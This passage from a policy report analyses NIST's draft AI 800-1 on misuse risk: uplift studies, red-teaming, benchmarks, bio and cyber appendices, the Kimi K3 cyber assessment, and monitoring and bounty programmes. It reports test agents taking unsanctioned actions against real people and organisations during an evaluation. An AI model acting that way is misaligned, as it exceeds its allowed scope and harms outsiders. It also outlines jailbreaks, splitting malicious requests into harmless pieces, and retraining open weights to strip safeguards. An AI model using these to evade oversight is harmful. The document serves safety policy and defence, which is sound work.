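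The comparison group matters as much as the sample size. Attackers already have other companies' models, so an estimate of marginal risk has to compare the new model with those. Suppose the developer adds a third group of 50 people who use the best model already on the market, and 16 of them succeed. The new model's estimated uplift then falls from 16 percentage points to four. The interval around that estimate runs from about −15 to 23 points, and a study would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. No developer is likely to pay for a study of that size for a single threat profile. Uplift studies of a practical size can show whether AI helps with a task, but they are poorly suited to measuring how much a new model adds to what competing models already provide, which is the quantity the draft emphasises.

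Uplift studies can also go out of date. In 2025 Active Site ran one in a wet laboratory, where people handle liquids and living material, and the models did not uplift the novices. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of the participants' exchanges with the models for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they report that the models had often given incorrect advice. The novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing experiments and that written advice conveys badly, was therefore probably not the only barrier. The accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. A model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of assembling them, while a 2026 model got both right.

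A better model would help the novices only a little if they failed because they lacked manual skill, but it might help them a great deal if they failed because they followed bad advice. In the second case, the reassuring result applies only to the models in the study. The work of Rodriguez and colleagues is a good reason to keep transcripts, which explain a result in a way that success rates cannot, and to repeat the study when models improve substantially. It does not show that novices would succeed today, since they need more than correct advice.

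Appendix C of the misuse draft covers uplift studies in one row of a table. NIST later announced a separate draft on these studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. Until NIST finalizes it, developers have to design their studies without settled guidance.

### Red-teaming the safeguards

Practice 4.2 concerns people who try to get harmful help from a system designed to refuse it. A red team's failure to get such help is evidence of safety only if the team tried hard and could have succeeded against weaker safeguards. Most of the institute's recommendations follow from this. The team should have a clearly defined task, a measure of success and an incentive to complete the task. Its members should have relevant expertise and differing perspectives, be independent of the developer, and have no reason to want the safeguards to hold. An employee whose bonus depends on the launch date, for example,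 may stop looking too soon. The institute also suggests waiving terms of service and legal liability, because testers who fear a ban or a lawsuit will avoid some of the most useful attacks.

A test team will find it harder to match the time attackers can spend. Ten testers working for a week put in about 400 hours. If 10,000 people each spend three hours trying to break a newly released chatbot, they put in 30,000 hours, and anyone who succeeds can tell the rest. The institute proposes compensating by making the team's job easier, for instance by giving it more access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces. The team should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. This is sensible, but the institute offers no way to convert extra access into hours of work, so a developer cannot be sure that it has compensated enough.

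Access to a model ranges from sending it requests through an API, while it runs on the developer's computers, to having its code and weights. The institute recommends finding the lowest level of access at which the team can reach its goal. If the team succeeds through the API, any customer might too. If it succeeds only after retraining the model, limits on access offer protection as long as the weights stay secret. A developer needs to know which is true when choosing between hosting the model and releasing its weights publicly.

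Testing a model with its safeguards on and off helps to show whether misuse attempts fail because the safeguards stop them or because the model isn't capable enough. If 12 of 20 attempts succeed without safeguards and three of 20 succeed with them, the safeguards have stopped about three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. A developer that tests only with the safeguards on could mistake an incapable model for a well-protected one, and would discover the error only after releasing a more capable model with the same safeguards.

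The three-quarters figure covers only the attacks the team knew about when it ran the test. The institute therefore asks developers to consider what information about defeating the safeguards may become public, whether they would learn of a new method before everyone else, and how quickly they could respond.

For each exercise, the developer should record the goal, the team's composition and expertise, and the time, resources and access it had. The summary of results should include the team's own interpretation of them, which is useful because the number of successes may not show whether the team ran out of time or ideas.

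### NIST's later work on automated tests

Before it turned to uplift, NIST addressed benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks and a cheaper way to measure risk. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it requested comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft numbered AI 800-2. The draft contains preliminary practices for running benchmarks automatically on language models and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. NIST wants evaluations to be valid, transparent and reproducible. Validity, meaning that a test measures what its users think it measures, matters most for misuse. For example, a developer can get the same result every time it runs a virology quiz and still learn nothing about whether the model would be useful in a laboratory.

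A separate NIST publication deals with the statistics of benchmark scores. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, it highlights generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can account for some questions being harder than others. When evaluators specify the regression correctly, it can measure uncertainty more precisely than the simpler methods many of them use, and reveal more about what the benchmark contains. An AI model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly scores 60% on that set, but its success rate on all questions of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 70%. If the developer plans to run more expensive tests on any model that reaches 65%, it cannot safely skip them because of this score.

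An average score can also conceal how consistently an agent performs. Researchers drew on their own work on the reliability of agents in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). For misuse, the importance of reliability depends on whether an attacker can try again. An agent that breaks into a practice server on 20% of attempts seems unreliable. If each attempt is independent and failure costs nothing, however, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

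1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If the first failure alerts the victim, the attacker's chance of success stays close to the original 20%. Evaluators should therefore match the number of attempts they allow to the threat profile, and report that number.

General benchmarks rarely fit one threat profile closely. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing evaluations around their own objectives. NIST took comments on it until 6 October 2026. Tests for particular fields are also appearing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that later in October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry.

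## Chemical, biological and cyber misuse in the draft's appendices

Two appendices make up nearly half of the second draft of AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses them to apply the draft's general objectives to chemical and biological misuse (Appendix D) and to cyberattacks (Appendix E). The appendices mostly describe what developers can do, while the main text more often describes what they should do, so the appendices leave even more to a developer's judgment.

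### Chemical and biological misuse

The institute suggests that government agencies provide threat profiles, because they know more than developers about who might want a chemical or biological weapon. Developers, who know what their models can do, would then work out how a model changes each profile. The appendix gives no procedure for requesting the profiles, so the arrangement depends on agencies being willing to share them.

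The institute separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from other actors. It sketches three of the latter: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with a doctorate or similar expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little of either. A state programme that already employs virologists gains little from a chatbot that explains virology. A novice may gain more, but still faces three sorts of barrier:

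- Technical barriers include gaps in scientific knowledge and practical laboratory skill.
- Operational barriers include the need for facilities, materials, money and time, and suppliers' screening of customers.
- Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult and the fear of getting caught.

Models can lower technical barriers more easily than operational ones. A model could also lower the motivational barrier by making a project seem manageable, even when its advice is wrong. Accuracy tests would miss this effect, so the institute suggests that uplift studies also record changes in participants' confidence and motivation.

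The harms range from the release of a known chemical in a crowded place to an epidemic or the use of a new agent. A developer decides which scenarios to study closely by weighing the severity of the harm, how much the model adds to what the actor could already do, and how likely models are to overcome the relevant barriers. Detailed profiles are mainly for developers whose models may extend what malicious actors can do. Other developers can usually compare their model with a proxy.

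The institute then sorts the capabilities worth testing into seven categories and gives each a "use profile", which guides how freely a developer should offer it:

| Use profile | Capabilities | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Bringing together scientific knowledge | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Laboratory assistance; laboratory automation; acquiring or making agents; designing agents and testing them on a computer | Proof of an institutional affiliation and closer monitoring |
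| Predominantly harmful | Weaponisation and dissemination; getting around biosecurity controls | Very restricted access and continuous monitoring |

Four of the seven categories fall in the middle row, where the same help is useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers. A developer can refuse requests in the bottom row with little harm to anyone else, but in the middle row it has to judge the user as well as the question. Institutional affiliation is an imperfect guide, since one of the institute's threat profiles describes a trained scientist.

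The institute recommends testing models with a combination of question sets, realistic requests for help, expert assessment and uplift studies. In January 2025, it already considered tests simpler than the real task to be of limited use, because leading models often matched human experts on them. It also suggests looking closely at the best performers in an uplift study, because a model that barely changes the average result could still give a few capable people the help they lacked. If test results conflict, it advises developers to err on the side of caution.

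The proposed safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, refusing or blocking harmful requests, limiting access, and working with suppliers. For instance, a signed digital certificate could show a company that makes synthetic DNA where a design came from and how the customer intends to use it. The institute adds that developers may not need the highest level of security for model weights unless they have identified a threat from well-resourced actors. That advice does not account for the possibility that a sophisticated thief could publish the weights, making them available to the unsophisticated actors whom the developer had kept out.

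The institute warned that if developers filter dangerous material out of training data, a model might still infer it from related biology, a thief could retrain the model on it, and legitimate research might be impeded. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch, in which filtering effectively reduced knowledge used as a stand-in for biological threats. It argues that filtering resists tampering better than safety training applied afterwards, which has usually withstood no more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective but did not necessarily withstand further training. Filtering is therefore worth doing, but a developer that publishes weights should test how much retraining it takes to restore the missing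 capability.

The institute acknowledges gaps in its evidence. There have been few chemical and biological attacks from which to estimate a baseline, and it is hard to turn a test score into a risk because an actor's skill and the barriers interact. New biological designs may have no existing baseline and no safe laboratory test.

### The Johns Hopkins comments

In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) welcomed Appendix D and recommended six changes to it. The most useful one concerns safeguards. The institute asks developers to document how their safeguards reduce risk, and the center replied that developers first need studies of which safeguards work. It proposed adding groups to uplift studies, each using a version of the model with a different level of protection. This would measure residual risk directly,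 but each added group would enlarge an already expensive study.

The center also wanted NIST to advise firmly against testing models on the actual synthesis of dangerous, transmissible agents. The draft says only that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes. The center feared that developers might run hazardous experiments to confirm that a red team had found something dangerous. The center's argument is stronger, because such an experiment could cause an accident or leave a written protocol that helps an attacker, and a harmless substitute provides much of the same evidence.

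A related recommendation was to give more prominence to accidental harm, such as when a well-meaning researcher follows a model's instructions and makes something toxic. This fits awkwardly with the main draft, which excludes accidental harm from its scope, although one sentence of Appendix D invites developers to consider it. Accidents also call for different remedies, because a warning may be enough for a careful researcher but will not stop someone who intends harm.

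The remaining recommendations were to mention the risk of reviving extinct pathogens, protect sensitive test results with proper cybersecurity, and test whether general-purpose models help people misuse specialised biological ones. Specialised models can be hard for non-experts to operate, so a chatbot that runs them for a novice could raise the risk of misuse more than one that only answers questions.

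The center's largest objection was that AI 800-1 still focuses on language models. It asked NIST to cover "foundation" biological models too, arguing that they meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model and pose the greatest risk of producing new, high-consequence pathogens. The legal definition probably excludes many of these models because they are too small or too specialised, but the safety argument does not depend on it, and NIST could still extend its voluntary guidance to them. NIST has published no known reply to the center, nor a third draft that would show which recommendations it accepted.

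### Cyber misuse

Appendix E begins with categories of attackers that defenders already use. It distinguishes hackers working for states from criminals seeking money, then divides each group by sophistication and aim, such as espionage or sabotage. It also covers people who sell access to hacked systems, political activists and individuals. For the stages of an attack, the institute refers developers to existing catalogues of attackers' techniques and suggests looking for bottlenecks, the steps that currently require the most time or skill.

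A model can relieve a bottleneck in three ways. Automation lets the same attacker make more attempts, attainment (the institute's term) makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility enables more people to attack. These correspond to three of the four factors that Murray and colleagues later multiplied together.

The institute illustrates automation with a simple calculation. If a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can complete 1 / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25 times as many attacks. For a type of crime that costs victims $800 million a year, the added risk would be

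0.25 × $800 million = $200 million a year.

The institute warns that the real effect may not be proportional. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, or cheaper attacks may attract new criminals, which would raise it. It says there is no consensus on how to model these effects. But the method at least starts from recorded losses, which are much more plentiful for cybercrime than for biological attacks.

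Developers can also test many cyber capabilities directly by having a model work on vulnerable software or a practice network. The institute recommends tests that are broad enough to cover the attacks of concern and hard enough that models can still improve on them. Puzzles from hacking competitions are useful for comparing models, but they are designed to be solvable, so a high score does not mean a model would succeed against real systems. Tests of social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people, are less developed because they need human subjects.

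Cyber safeguards are difficult because the same abilities are useful for defence. A request to find flaws in a program may come from its developer or from an attacker, who can split a malicious task into harmless-looking parts. The institute therefore recommends monitoring an account's behaviour over time as well as individual requests. It also suggests releasing a capable model to verified defenders first, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the model. The repairs protect systems only once people install them, and many old systems can no longer receive any.

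Protecting the weights matters more here than in Appendix D, because the people most interested in misusing a model for hacking may also have the skills to steal it. The institute advises developers to plan for attackers, including states, wherever theft would undermine their other safeguards.

| | Chemical and biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attacker with good advice | Materials, equipment and manual skill | Defences, detection and the difficulty of the target |
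| How harm grows | One attack could be catastrophic, especially if the agent spreads | Software can repeat an attack on many targets |
| Baseline evidence | Few past attacks | Many recorded incidents and estimates of their cost |
| Realistic testing | Slow and sometimes dangerous, so testers use harmless substitutes | Possible from start to finish on practice systems |
| Value to defenders | Research into treatments and countermeasures | Finding and repairing the same flaws that attackers seek |

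These differences affect how a developer should respond to a high score. In biology, the developer should next find out whether a person could use the model's knowledge to produce a physical result. A high cyber score may already show that the model can perform the dangerous act, and the harder question is whether attackers or defenders will make better use of that capability.

Cyber tests are not always harmless either. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs, with a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. The draft assumes that testers can use isolated or otherwise harmless settings, and the incident shows that agents can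 act against outsiders when a test is not isolated.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI, the renamed US institute, tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two direct tests of the kind Appendix E recommends.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and the official fix. A program then checks the model's progress against 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to executing code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. V8's normal defences stay on, which makes the test more realistic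 than one that counts any crash as a success.

The other test simulated a company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The comparison models were GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks as of June 2026, and a group of leading US models that the institutes did not name (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The ExploitBench scores to one decimal place come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

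| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

UK AISI and CAISI charted 95% confidence intervals for the ExploitBench scores but did not give the bounds as numbers. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar ones, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, since 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.3% to 45% for its success rate. The two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it six and seven times out of ten.

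The headline gap between Kimi K3 and the US models is a poor measure of marginal risk. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but paying customers get the versions with safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker looking for an unrestricted tool would more likely compare it with GLM-5.2, which it beat by about eight points on ExploitBench and six steps in the network. Stronger refusals might not have restricted Kimi K3 for long, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as NIST noted of GLM-5.2.

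The assessment answers Appendix E's questions about relative performance and whether the safeguards worked. It also shows that the model can sometimes carry out a long attack unaided. But ExploitBench supplies the flaw, so it does not test whether a model can discover one. The simulated network had no active defenders, contained a deliberate route to the target and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. Neither test measured how much Kimi K3 would help a human attacker or a defender, or how well it could deceive people. Lee and Brumley also warn against reading ExploitBench scores as real-world attack rates, because the benchmark leaves out the work of making an exploit reliable and usable outside the test.

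The institutes also ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, which made their interval for that rating wider than for other models. AISI planned to run its broader set of tests once the weights were public.

The scores may also understate what a determined user could get from a model. When Lee and Brumley added automatic prompts during the task, GPT-5.5 built intermediate attack tools for 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. The best setup therefore differs between models, and testing with only one can miss some of a model's ability. Memorised solutions could inflate the scores, since the flaws are public. Lee and Brumley's grader changes memory addresses between rounds so that a copied address fails, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

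AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gap may be the more useful figure for a developer considering Appendix E's staged release, because defenders with early access to a closed model may have roughly that long before anyone can download a comparable one.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, so users can keep their copies unchanged whatever Moonshot does next. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October the company announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with reduced offensive cyber abilities, and said it would publish those weights too. Evaluators now need to test whether the reduction also makes the model worse at defence,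 and how much retraining would undo it.

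## Monitoring, disclosure and roles along the supply chain

Before release, a developer can only predict how others will use its model. Objective 6 of the draft misuse guidance covers finding out how they actually use it and responding, and Objective 7 covers disclosure. Both are much easier for a developer that runs the model on its own computers than for one that has published the weights.

### Watching for misuse

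The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends monitoring every channel through which people reach a model, while protecting users' privacy. No company can pay people to read every conversation, so the institute suggests a tiered approach in which cheap software scans everything and people examine what it flags.

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a model each day, and 100 of these are attempts at serious misuse. A fast classifier flags 90% of the attempts but also one harmless conversation in a thousand, which produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. If a reviewer can read 100 conversations a day, the developer needs about 100 reviewers, who will spend 99% of their time on innocent people's conversations. If the developer adds a slower, more accurate classifier that passes on 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, about 86 attempts and 200 harmless conversations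 remain, which three reviewers can read.

The other 14 attempts never reach a reviewer, so the developer cannot tell from its review queue how many it misses. Reading conversations at random would not help much, because even a sample of 10,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including an attempt. Planting test attempts works better, and the institute recommends checking detection systems periodically, including through red-teaming. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025) asked for developers to assess their mitigation over time as well as their detection. That would fill a gap, since the draft suggests drills for the response team but no check on whether mitigations worked, such as whether a banned user opened another account.

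The institute recommends preparing to respond to misuse by deciding who is responsible, planning for new kinds of misuse, and working out how incidents will affect later releases.

### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders will find some flaws that monitoring misses. NIST therefore recommends a formal process for handling concerns from the public, employees and contractors, with protection and rewards for people who report problems.

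Researchers need protection because an honest test of a model's refusals can look like an attack. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. The draft proposes a safe harbour, in which a developer publicly promises not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts if they follow its disclosure policy. That policy explains how to report a flaw, when to make it public and how the developer will respond. The institute also suggests giving vetted researchers versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

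*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise recommends protection against both lawsuits and account suspensions, and notes that developers can promise much of this by contract without waiting for legislation. But a company can waive only its own claims. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the US Justice Department had to announce separately that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Sexual imagery of children is a harder problem, because merely possessing the evidence of a flaw may be a crime. The draft's safe-harbour practice includes no advice for researchers on handling such evidence.

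The institute also recommends paying bounties to people who find flaws. Its definition of a model flaw includes weaknesses in safeguards, so a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass them, would qualify.

### What developers would disclose

Under Objective 7, a developer publishes regular transparency reports on its test methods and results, safeguards, relevant training data and internal decision process. The reports should also include guidance for companies that build on the model on how to manage misuse. The developer shares more detail, including threat profiles, with other organisations where this is safe. It also sends verified reports of misuse to incident databases and other developers in a standard format.

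Each practice would leave some evidence, though an outsider could check some of it much more easily than the rest:

| Practice | Record the draft suggests | What an outsider could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Monitor | Monitoring methods for each channel, and how the developer tests them | Whether any channel lacks monitoring |
| 6.2 Respond | The response process and who is responsible | Whether a process exists, but not how well it works |
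| 6.3 Take reports | Policies for internal and external reports | How the company handles a real report |
| 6.4 Safe harbour | Disclosure policy, legal promise and process for vetted access | The exact wording, and whether the company keeps its promise |
| 6.5 Bounties | Terms and submission process | Which flaws qualify |
| 7.1 Transparency | A public report | Whether independent tests agree with it |
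| 7.2 Share practices | Who receives information, and what kind | Whether the recipients confirm it |
| 7.3 Report incidents | The reporting process, with an example | Whether known incidents appear in databases |

The institute intends these records for internal use or outside sharing, so the developer decides who reads them, apart from the public policies and reports. The institute reserves one of the most revealing records for internal use, a summary of possible weaknesses in the developer's tests and risk management and of errors in its past disclosures. Staff may write more candidly if attackers and competitors will never read the summary, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could read it without exposing it to either group. The draft also does not ask for response times, so an outsider could confirm that a company has an incident process without learning, for example, that it took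 three weeks to close a dangerous account.

### Who does what

The draft is mainly for the company that first develops a model, but it suggests roles for eight other groups:

| Group | Suggested role | Most relevant objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers, such as cloud companies | Protect weights and other sensitive parts of the model | 3 |
| Model hosting platforms | Set terms of service; monitor for misuse and report it | 6, 7 |
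| Downstream developers and deployers | Choose safeguards and uses suited to their own product | All, especially 5 and 6 |
| Distribution platforms, such as app stores | Set terms of service; add safeguards; monitor and report | 6, 7 |
| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Test models, review records and help set standards | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| Academics and other researchers | Develop better safeguards and measurements | 1, 4, 5 |
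| Government agencies | Study classified risks, enforce the law and spread information | None named |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws | None named |

To see how these roles interact, suppose a ransomware gang subscribes to a coding assistant that a small company has built on a large developer's model. The gang asks for malware in harmless-looking pieces and plans to use it to lock the records of a chain of dental clinics.

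The developer may notice the attack first, if its software flags several requests that make sense only as parts of one. Because those requests arrive under the small company's account, the developer can block them or cut off the assistant and all its honest customers, but it cannot ban the gang alone unless the small company supplies an identifier for each user. The small company may have no misuse classifier of its own, but it knows the gang's login and payment details. The developer should tell it straight away so that it can close the gang's account. The cloud provider may know only how much computing power the model uses, and the app store that offers the assistant may know nothing until somebody complains.

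If the developer misses the requests, the clinics will probably be the first to notice anything, and they may not know that the gang used AI. A security researcher who studies the malware might suspect it, but would still have to work out which developer to tell.

Closing the account doesn't stop the gang from moving to a rival's model, so the developer should send a verified report to other developers and an incident database, as the draft recommends, and inform the police, who can pursue the gang itself. If anyone discovers the plan before the attack, warning the clinics is most urgent. The institute recommends working with law enforcement, but it sets no deadline for reporting incidents and lets each developer decide which kinds to report. It also doesn't specify who should warn an intended victim, so the developer and the small company could each assume that the other had done it.

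### When anyone can download the weights

If the gang downloads the same model and runs it on rented machines, the developer receives no requests to scan and has no account to close. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) identifies monitoring and access control as the two safeguards that developers use at deployment, and neither works on a downloaded copy.

The draft's main answer is staged release, in which the developer studies how people use the model through an API before deciding whether to publish the weights. This is good advice, but a trial that reveals little misuse is weak evidence that publication will be safe, because serious attackers may avoid a monitored API and wait for the download. Letting trusted testers retrain the model during the trial would show more of what those attackers could do.

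After a model is published, hosting platforms do more of the work of limiting misuse. They can enforce their terms of service, and the institute recommends that developers work with them to address versions "intended to increase misuse", such as a copy retrained to write malware. Removing that copy from a platform makes it harder to find but doesn't delete it from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Intent can also be hard to judge, because a version without refusals is useful to both criminals and red teams.

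The developer should also keep a feedback channel open so that it learns of incidents. Appendix E recommends that it follow forums, news reports and cybersecurity advisories regardless of how it releases its model. In the example, the developer might learn of the attack weeks later from a security firm's bulletin. It could then warn defenders, publish advice for companies using the model and change its plans for the next model.

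The draft leaves several practical questions open:

- It doesn't say how long the API stage should last, or what evidence would justify moving on from it.
- It doesn't say how long a developer should keep collecting reports about an old model.
- Its suggested role for compute providers is to protect weights, which is little help once the weights are public. It does not say what a company renting machines to the gang should look for.
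- It does not divide responsibility between the original developer and someone who retrains the model. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, argued that responsibility for open models extends beyond the initial developer, and the draft agrees in principle.

### How far developers have gone

Even for hosted models, companies have adopted these practices unevenly. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Among companies that supply models, only 8% lacked one. Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. Only about one in five of all vendors, including those with no policy, offered any safe harbour. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other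 companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Companies can adopt it, which should at least save them from drafting their own.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know about the existing options. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many organisations, which would help the researcher in the ransomware example.

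Bounties often exclude the flaws most relevant to misuse. Eleven of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned jailbreaks, but only three of those eleven accepted jailbreak reports. One vendor reasoned that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That reasoning makes sense in ordinary security, which protects the user, but not for misuse, where the user is the attacker.

OpenAI (2026) also excluded jailbreaks from the public bounty for safety flaws that it opened in March, though it handles some of them privately. In July it turned a temporary bounty for biological risks into a continuing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its whole set of test questions, to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Its general bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026). The biological programme accepts only approved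 applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable while a method of extracting dangerous advice still works, but it keeps outsiders from learning how many methods researchers found and how quickly OpenAI blocked them.

In a May 2025 update, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an invite-only bounty for defeating the company's misuse classifiers. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, if the jailbreaks drew out information related to biological threats. Accepting such reports is close to the feedback channel the draft recommends, because it can reveal methods attackers are already sharing.

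Outsiders have less information for judging monitoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies described their safeguards against misuse in general terms, and that none proved its safeguards were adequate for the risk thresholds it had set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring, and that there is limited evidence of how well safeguards work in real use. Developers could supply some of that evidence by publishing how many planted misuse attempts their monitoring catches, without revealing how the classifiers work.

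## What public commenters asked for and what NIST changed

NIST opened AI 800-1 to public comment twice, from 26 July to 9 September 2024 and from 15 January to 15 March 2025. NIST has issued no final version, so only the first round has had a visible effect. The second draft contains much of what commenters requested, including an explicit focus on marginal risk, roles for companies other than the developer, and three new appendices. NIST also cut some of the first draft's firmest language, such as its advice to set explicit risk thresholds, but did not list those cuts among its changes.

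### Who took part

NIST says it received feedback on the first draft from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. It does not break that number down by type, and there may have been fewer submissions than experts, since several people can sign one letter. There is no known count for the second round.

The known commenters are mostly trade associations, free-market think tanks, civil-liberties groups, AI governance researchers and university scholars. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *NIST AI 800-1 Initial Public Draft* (2024), and Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, commented in the first round. No leading model developer writing in its own name, cloud provider, or organisation of people whose images have been abused is among the known commenters, though NIST's total is high enough that all three could have commented. Their absence matters most for disputes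 about what is feasible, because the companies that run these tests know more about that than the associations that represent them.

### The objectives before and after

The U.S. AI Safety Institute renamed all seven objectives between the two drafts and changed the substance of most of them.

| First draft | Second draft | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk | The forecast of capabilities now comes first |
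| 2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk | Developers match safeguards to capabilities instead of setting risk thresholds |
| 3. Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Applies only to models that need careful storage |
| 4. Measure the risk of misuse | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | A new appendix covers test design |
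| 5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | A condition for release becomes a basis for deciding |
| 6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse | The public can report concerns, as well as staff |
| 7. Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices | Independent recipients of information disappear |

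### Practices that developers may not be able to carry out

The first draft recommended measuring things that, according to its own opening list, nobody yet knew how to measure well. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) asked NIST to supply technical guidance for every practice and to call a practice "aspirational" where no such guidance exists. SIIA's reason was as much legal as scientific, because lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into statutes, including Colorado's new AI law. A regulator might therefore one day require a practice that no company knows how to perform.

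Other commenters shared the complaint. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society objected in their joint comment, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), that the seven objectives read as if the uncertainties were absent or easy to resolve. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, wanted NIST to recommend research into the missing methods instead of assuming that developers could already apply them.

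NIST accepted this in part. SIIA had wanted the word "aspirational" used more often, but the second draft removed it, changing the definition of an objective from "an aspirational outcome" to "a target outcome". However, the U.S. AI Safety Institute added the footnote in which it acknowledges that some objectives may be out of reach, and it advised developers to allow for immature measurement methods. It also acknowledged that safeguards themselves are often underdeveloped. The first draft had mentioned only the difficulty of evaluating them, an omission that CDT and Data & Society had pointed out.

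Labeling the aspirational practices individually would have been more useful than a general footnote, because the draft presents routine and speculative practices in the same form. Requiring two employees to act together before anyone can reach the weights is ordinary security engineering, while estimating how many more attacks a model will cause is close to guesswork. Every practice in the draft is already optional, so little would be lost if companies read "aspirational" as "optional".

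### How much to ask of the first developer

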